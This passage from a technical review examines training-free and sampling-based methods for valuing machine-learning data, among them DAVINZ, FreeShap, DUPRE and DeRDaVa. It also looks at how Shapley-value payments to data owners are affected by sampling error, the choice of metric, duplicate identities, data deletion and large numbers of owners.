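Wu and colleagues write that DAVINZ "consistently achieves better correlations and lower evaluation costs" than the other two training-free methods. Its evaluation costs are lower in every row of the table, but its correlations are the best of the three in only 9 of 12 comparisons. Influence functions did better on both correlation measures for CIFAR-10 with VGG13, and robust volume ranked the owners better on the Ising data with CNN8. Given the standard errors, these losses could be due to chance, as could one or two of the narrower wins.

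They also describe the correlations as comparable to those from training, with less than a thirtieth of the computation. The reduction was that large on the image tasks, but only 10-fold and 17-fold on the Ising data. "Comparable" is fair for CIFAR-10, where 300 epochs of training did not match the reference well either. It overstates the result for MNIST with VGG13, where the Spearman correlation was 0.52 for DAVINZ and 0.98 for training. With a correlation of 0.52, a method typically puts about a third of owner pairs in the wrong order, which is a lot if payment depends on rank.

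The near-perfect result on the Ising data with MLP10 is less impressive than it looks because the owners' data came from similar distributions and each owner had about twice as many examples as the one before, so size again largely determines value. The largest owner also held half the data, and one extreme value can dominate a Pearson correlation.

These correlations don't test Shapley values, which Wu and colleagues computed in a separate run with 100 owners. The owners held 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 500 CIFAR-10 images. With 1,000 sampled orders, the calculation took a few hours and replaced the training of roughly 20,000 networks. The values rose with dataset size, as expected, but their accuracy was not tested, because computing reference values would have required the training that DAVINZ avoids.

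Computing Shapley values also requires choosing a score for the empty pool, because the formula divides by $m$, which is zero when the pool has no data. This choice adds the same amount to every owner's value, so it changes each owner's share of the payment but not the ranking.

The scores also depend on the random starting weights. With VGG13, a new random start changed a dataset's score by 11.5% on average, compared with 1.7% for the accuracy of a trained network. With ResNet34, a deeper version of ResNet18, the changes were 3.4% for the score and 5.2% for the accuracy. Anyone using DAVINZ to set payments should average over several starts, because an owner could otherwise lose money from an unlucky start.

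### The two rivals

Wu and Low had both worked on robust volume a year earlier. In the DAVINZ paper, they and Shu object that volumes become extremely large when the inputs have many features, and that the method ignores useful information in the validation set. To use robust volume on images, they first trained a network to reduce each image to ten features. That training probably accounts for most of the computation reported for robust volume in the table.

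DAVINZ avoids these problems by using a validation set again. The hospitals no longer have to label the validation patients, but they still have to agree on which patients to include. If the owners cannot agree, the volume method or the equal mixture of everyone's data is still the better option.

Influence functions rely on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and their accuracy guarantees require a convex loss, which deep networks do not have. Wu and colleagues also point out that the influence of a dataset is the sum of its points' influences. Removing one image of the digit zero hardly matters when a thousand others remain, so the sum of a thousand such small effects is a poor estimate of the effect of removing every zero.

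More recently, Li, Zhao and colleagues found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions also perform poorly on language models in most settings. They attribute this to approximation errors, uncertain convergence during fine-tuning, and the definition of influence itself, which tracks changes in a model's parameters that need not match changes in its behavior. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the Hessian with statistics from random sampling around the trained weights. Outperforming classical influence functions is therefore less impressive than it seemed in 2022.

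### Later work on avoiding training

Independent evidence on DAVINZ comes mainly from researchers who use it as a baseline for their own methods. In *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025) derive a similar bound for mixtures of real and synthetic data. Their score restores the training loss and a term for dataset size, both of which DAVINZ drops. They report that it correlates better with reference values than their baselines do on image and language tasks. However, the score has four weights to set, and the researchers have an interest in their own method winning.

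*Data Distribution Valuation Using Generalized Bayesian Inference* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) also uses DAVINZ as a training-free baseline. The paper's own method, by contrast, compares people who label data by training a small model on a sample from each person and estimating how well that model would transfer to the validation set.

DAVINZ values whole datasets. In *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model*, Ki, Choi and Chung (2023) object that it provides no efficient way to value single examples. Their complexity-gap score measures how much $y^\top H^{-1} y$ falls when one example is removed, where $y$ holds the labels and $H$ is a kernel matrix for a very wide two-layer network. They compute every example's score from a single matrix inversion, without a validation set.

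If $H$ is the earlier two-point matrix, each point scores 0.17 when the labels agree and 1.5 when they conflict. Unusual or mislabeled examples get high scores. Ki and colleagues removed the 40% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest scores and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Their method therefore keeps difficult examples, whereas DAVINZ gives difficult datasets lower scores. Both approaches can make sense, because an easy example is often redundant when the dataset already has many like it. But a high complexity gap doesn't show whether an example is rare and useful or has the wrong label.

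Low's group returned to the NTK in *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024). Their method, FreeShap, values the individual examples used to fine-tune a language model. It computes the kernel from the model's pretrained weights instead of random ones, and it does not use an error bound. For each subset $S$ of the training data, it predicts the label of a test input $x$ directly:

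$$f_S(x) = k_S(x)^\top K_S^{-1} y_S$$

Here $K_S$ holds the kernel values between pairs of examples in $S$, $k_S(x)$ holds those between the test input and each example, and $y_S$ holds the labels. The method computes the full kernel matrix once and reuses the relevant rows and columns for every subset. The utility is the accuracy of these predictions on labeled test data, so unlike DAVINZ, FreeShap can penalize labels that are consistently wrong.

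To check the approximation, Wang, Lin and colleagues compared it with Shapley values computed by actually fine-tuning BERT, a small language model. They used 500 training examples from each of four text datasets and compared the values of 50. The Pearson correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.84 and the Spearman correlations from 0.53 to 0.73. Both were higher than those for a shortcut that trains for only one pass through the data. When they flipped 10% of the labels, FreeShap found the errors faster than the other methods in seven of eight experiments.

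Deleting every example with a negative value would still be risky. Wang, Lin and colleagues placed each of 50 examples in five different training sets and checked whether its value kept the same sign. With training sets of 500, the sign varied for 18% to 56% of the 50 examples under FreeShap, compared with 86% to 98% under leave-one-out. With training sets of 2,000, it varied for 44% to 66% under FreeShap. FreeShap also requires access to the model's weights and so far covers only classification, not text generation.

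*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* also uses a gradient-based kernel. It approximates the trained network with a simpler model built from the same kind of gradients, then values training examples by how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without them.

To reduce computation further, Cai, Wang and Low (2026), in *EULoInf*, examined whether easily computed features could predict which fine-tuning examples have the most influence. They found that these tend to be examples with highly uncertain predictions. But uncertain examples can be either helpful or just noisy, much like examples with a high complexity gap, so EULoInf also uses gradients to estimate whether learning from an example would lower the validation loss.

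Cai and colleagues report that EULoInf matches or beats earlier methods at finding wrong labels and selecting data, while using less than half the time and memory. Its results on these tasks are better evidence for the method than any agreement with influence values, because they derive it from the influence function, which Li and colleagues found unreliable for large language models.

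## Checking the values before anyone is paid

The values a central party computes may be a poor basis for payment even when the data owners have agreed on a utility. The central party may have sampled too few coalitions, or another reasonable validation set might have produced a different ranking. One owner may have registered under two names, or an owner may later withdraw its data.

Researchers have studied these problems mostly in simulations. None of the work described so far documents a data market that has paid its suppliers by these methods. In their 2022 survey, Sim and colleagues mention Ocean Protocol, a marketplace for data, and the Data Dividend Project, which organizes consumers to demand payment from technology companies. They cite both as signs of interest in what data is worth, not as users of Shapley values.

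### Sampling error

In the hospital example, A and B hold the same records, so A adds 6 if it arrives before B and nothing otherwise. If the central party samples ten orders at random, the chance that A arrives before B in exactly five of them is only about one in four. Otherwise, the two hospitals get different values despite having identical records. C adds 4 in every order, so its estimate is always right.

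Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, point out that estimating Shapley values by sampling breaks the symmetry property that people cite to justify using them. They replace exact fairness with approximate fairness that holds with a stated probability. Each owner gets an error allowance of $\varepsilon_1|\phi_i| + \varepsilon_2$, which is a percentage of its true value $\phi_i$ plus a fixed amount. If two owners have equal true values, their estimates must differ by no more than their combined allowances. If one owner contributes more than another, its estimate must not fall below the other's by more than that same margin. Useless data must get an estimate within $\varepsilon_2$ of zero. The estimates count as fair if all these conditions hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$.

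To find $\delta$, they give each estimate $\hat\phi_i$ a fidelity score:

$$f_i = \frac{(|\phi_i| + \varepsilon_2/\varepsilon_1)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)}$$

Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity is far from its mean. Here it implies that an estimate's error exceeds its allowance with probability at most $1/(\varepsilon_1^2 f_i)$. If all $n$ owners' estimates use the same sampled orders, then $\delta = n/(\varepsilon_1^2 f)$, where $f$ is the lowest fidelity score.

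For hospital A, the credit in a random order has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3. With no fixed allowance, its fidelity score equals the number of sampled orders. A 10% allowance and a 95% guarantee for three hospitals require 6,000 orders. Roughly 400 would be enough, but the requirement is higher because Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution of errors. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not tight.

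Their algorithm, greedy active estimation, uses each new sample on the owner with the lowest fidelity score. It would soon stop sampling hospital C and concentrate on A and B. It also learns which coalition sizes tend to produce large marginal contributions and samples those sizes more often.

To test greedy active estimation, Zhou and colleagues drew 50 training examples, duplicated each one and valued all 100. Each method could compute 2,000 marginal contributions after a start-up phase. On synthetic data, greedy active estimation gave the two copies of an example clearly different values less often than five existing methods did.

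They also estimated robust-volume Shapley values for ten owners with 100 credit card records each. The average error was 3.9% with plain random sampling and 2.1% with the best version of their algorithm. A version without a safeguard that pulls the sampling back toward uniform had an error of 10%, worse than plain random sampling. Ten owners form only 1,023 coalitions, fewer than the 1,300 marginal contributions that each method sampled, so the experiment tests the algorithm's accuracy but not whether it saves computation.

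A later method from the group, *DUPRE* (Pham, Sim and colleagues, 2025), trains models for some coalitions and predicts the utilities of the others with a Gaussian process. This is a model that estimates an unknown value from known values nearby and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. Two coalitions are "nearby" if their pooled data is similar. DUPRE measures similarity by projecting both datasets onto a random line, computing how far the points of one would have to move to match the other, and averaging over many lines. The measure also accounts for labels. If A and B hold the same records, training a model on the pooled data of A and C is enough to predict the utility of the coalition of B and C.

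With eight owners of CIFAR-10 images, Pham and colleagues trained models for 100 of the 255 coalitions. The calculation took 5,893 seconds, compared with 12,458 for training on every coalition. The estimated Shapley values had a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with the exact ones. The Kendall correlation, which compares the order of each pair of owners, was only 0.66, so about one pair in six was in the wrong order. Training on ten more coalitions, chosen to reduce the uncertainty most, raised the correlations to 0.93 and 0.68.

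DUPRE halves the computation, a much smaller reduction than DAVINZ achieves, but it can be used with any utility. Its main weakness is probably that the distance compares proportions and not amounts. The distance between a pool of 100 images and a pool of 10,000 from the same source is close to zero, although the larger pool would usually train a better model. Pham and colleagues say that accuracy is not guaranteed for every dataset or utility, and recommend checking the predictions against some coalitions with known utilities.

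### The choice of metric and validation set

Taking more samples does not help if the owners disagree about what to measure. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) valued training examples from eight public datasets using two standard measures of a classifier, accuracy and the F1 score. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are positive with the share of positive cases that the classifier flags.

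The table gives the Kendall correlation between the two sets of values. A correlation of 1 means both metrics rank the examples in the same order, and −1 means they rank them in opposite orders.

| Dataset | Shapley value | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 |
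| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |

On the Credit data, switching metrics reverses the order of almost three-quarters of all pairs under the Shapley value. Independent sampling errors would push the correlation between the two rankings toward zero, not this far below it. The Banzhaf index gives a more stable ranking on seven of the eight datasets, which is a reason to use it when only the ranking matters, though a stable ranking can still be a bad one.

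Additivity, the Shapley property that seemed unnecessary when one party does all the computing, is useful here. If the parties disagree about which of two utilities to use, the central party can compute everyone's values under both. It can then find the values under any weighted average of the two utilities by averaging the two sets of values with the same weights, without any further training. Tamine and colleagues use this to measure how stable a ranking is as the weights change. The F1 score is not exactly a weighted average, so they approximate it. Hospitals that disagree over how much weight to give women or young patients could see the whole range of possible payments before agreeing on one.

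Errors in the validation data can also change the values. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the validation inputs and left the training data unchanged. Their model was a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels each point according to the five training examples closest to it. On synthetic data and six real datasets, the training examples' Shapley values shrank toward zero, and fewer of them were positive.

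The noise gives validation points different neighbors. Near the boundary between two classes, positive and negative contributions then tend to cancel. Farther away, the noise mainly reduces the number of training examples that make a positive contribution. In a test with two validation points, the number of training examples with positive values fell by about 700 when both points were far from the boundary, and by 300 to 500 when at least one was near it.

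The effect of this on payments is less clear, because Shen and colleagues mainly report the spread of the values and how many are positive. If every value shrank by the same percentage, each owner's share of a fixed sum would stay the same. Their proposed correction restores both the spread and the number of positive values to their original levels, but it requires results from the clean validation set, and a buyer who had that set could use it to value the data directly.

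Jahagirdar, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set*, also find that the choice of validation set can change values significantly. They replace the validation set with cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data and tests a model on that part. To save time, they use a simple kernel regression model for this step. They report that the resulting values generally match or outperform those from the original methods. But the test data now comes from the training data, so an error that most of the data shares could still go unnoticed.

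These findings apply most directly to methods that use validation accuracy, such as FreeShap. DAVINZ does not use the validation labels, but noise in the validation inputs would still change its distance term. Robust volume and information gain need no validation set, but somebody has to choose the cube width for the first and the Bayesian model for the second. With any of these methods, it would be sensible to recompute the values under a few other reasonable validation sets or settings, and not to pay for differences that disappear.

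### False identities

Now suppose hospital A registers twice, under two names, with the same records. Three participants then hold the records worth 6, and each arrives first in a third of the orders. A, its duplicate and B get 2 each, so A collects 4 instead of 3, at B's expense. With nine names, A would collect 5.4 and B would get 0.6.

Copies already add nothing to the utility in this example, since the full pool is worth 10 with or without the double. The problem arises when the Shapley value splits the credit equally among everyone who holds the records, counting A as two holders. Robust volume would not solve this, because it only limits how much copies can add to a pool's utility. Sim and colleagues therefore list two separate requirements. Replication robustness is a property of the utility and concerns copied points inside a dataset, while clone robustness is a property of the valuation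 formula and concerns an owner who joins again with the same dataset.

The Banzhaf index would help only if nobody rescales its values. It initially gives A, B and C the same 3, 3 and 4. After A registers twice, each holder of the shared records gets 1.5, so A's total is still 3. But the values now add up to 8.5, and if the central party scales them up to pay out the full 10, A collects about 3.5.

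Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, make every identity pay to take part. In their market, each party both supplies data and buys the resulting model, and pays for the improvement over the model it could have trained alone. The market then divides this money using Shapley values for a new utility:

$$v'(S) = G(S) + \sum_{j \in S}\left[G(S) - G(\{j\})\right]$$

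Here $G(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on the data of coalition $S$. The sum adds the improvement that each member enjoys.

Suppose the hospitals pay one unit of money per unit of improvement. A and B would each pay 4 to go from 6 to 10, and C would pay 6, for a total of 14. The new Shapley values are 6, 6 and 12, so A and B get back 3.5 each and C gets 7. A therefore pays a net 0.5 for a much better model. If A cheats by registering twice, it pays 4 twice and gets back about 2.9 twice, for a net cost of 2.2, so cheating now leaves it worse off.

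Ohrimenko and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with one honest party and one dishonest party that submitted up to four copies of itself. The dishonest party's combined Shapley value grew with the number of copies when accuracy was the utility, but stayed equal to the honest party's under the new utility.

According to Sim and colleagues, the robust version gives up group rationality, the property that values add up to the utility of the full pool. Ohrimenko and colleagues prove that the money paid in equals the money paid out. Both can be true, as in the hospital example, where the market pays out exactly the 14 it collects but the pool's utility is 10.

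A bigger drawback in practice may be that the market excludes people who only want to sell, such as a patient who has medical records but no use for a model. The proof also assumes that new data adds at least as much value to a large dataset as to a small one, although additional data usually brings diminishing returns. Ohrimenko and colleagues note that this assumption is sufficient but not necessary, and the hospital example violates it without making cheating profitable. They reject an earlier proposal by Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar to mark down data that resembles other data, because it would also cut the payments of honest owners like B.

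### Withdrawn data

Data protection laws in the European Union and California give people a right to have their data deleted. If B withdraws its records, A becomes the only source of those records, and A's Shapley value rises from 3 to 6. The central party could recompute all the values after each deletion, but that takes more training and might mean asking owners to return money.

*DeRDaVa* (Tian, Sim and colleagues, 2023) instead accounts for likely deletions from the start. An owner's score is their average Shapley value over all the sets of owners who might remain, weighted by the probability of each set. The value is zero for any set that no longer includes the owner.

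Suppose A and C will certainly stay and B will stay with probability 0.7. B's score is $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$, A's is $0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 6 = 3.9$, and C's is still 4. Multiplying each Shapley value by the owner's probability of staying would also give B 2.1, but it would leave A at 3, with no credit for being B's backup. A cautious buyer can use a second version, Risk-DeRDaVa, which averages only over the worst outcomes. Over the worst 30%, A gets 6 and B gets nothing.

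In simulations with ten data sources, Tian and colleagues deleted data at random and recomputed the values. On average, the recomputed values matched the DeRDaVa scores almost exactly and differed considerably from the values before deletion. Because a DeRDaVa score is defined as such an average, the match is good evidence that the calculation works, but not that anyone can forecast deletions.

The probabilities are the weak point because a party can misreport them. B could raise its score from 2.1 to 3 by promising to stay, which would also lower A's from 3.9 to 3. B receives the same payment whether it later stays or leaves, so the score gives it no reason to keep its promise. Tian and colleagues leave preventing such misreporting to future work.

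### Large datasets and many owners

Two theoretical results describe what happens to Shapley values at scale. Agussurja, Xu and Low (2022), in *On the Convergence of the Shapley Value in Parametric Bayesian Learning Games*, keep the number of owners fixed and let each owner's dataset grow. Their utility is close to the group's earlier information gain. It measures how far a coalition's data moves a Bayesian model from its starting beliefs. With $m$ records per owner and $k$ parameters, it is approximately

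$$v(S) \approx \tfrac{k}{2}\log m + \text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\mathcal{I}_S|$$

where $\mathcal{I}_S$ is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the coalition's data identifies the true parameters. Only the last term differs between coalitions. As $m$ grows, the values themselves increase without limit, but the difference between any two owners' values settles at a fixed amount. The central party can estimate that amount from the Fisher information alone, without computing the full utilities.

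Payments in proportion to Shapley values drift toward an equal split as owners contribute more records, even if one owner's records are more informative. In an example with a one-parameter model and two owners, each of the better owner's records is four times as informative as each of the other's. The difference between their values settles at about 0.69 as the number of records grows. If the model starts from a standard normal distribution centered on the true parameter, the better owner's share is about 63% with 100 records each, but only 55% with a million each.

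*An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* keeps one owner's dataset fixed and adds more and more owners drawn from the same population. It assumes that the utility changes smoothly with the mix of data in the pool. With $I$ owners in total, the fixed owner's Shapley value is then approximately

$$\frac{n_i\,c_i}{\bar n} \times \frac{1}{I}\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{I-1}\right)$$

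where $n_i$ is the size of its dataset and $\bar n$ is the average size. The number $c_i$ measures how far the owner's data differs from everyone else's in ways that affect the utility. Copying every record doubles $n_i$ without changing $c_i$, so under such a utility, copying would roughly double an owner's value in a large pool.

The last factor is 0.28 for ten owners, 0.052 for a hundred and 0.0075 for a thousand. The approximation improves slowly as the pool grows, because its error shrinks only slightly faster than the value itself, but it still gives a sense of how accurate the sampling has to be. An error equal to 5% of an owner's value in a pool of ten would be almost twice the owner's entire value in a pool of a thousand.
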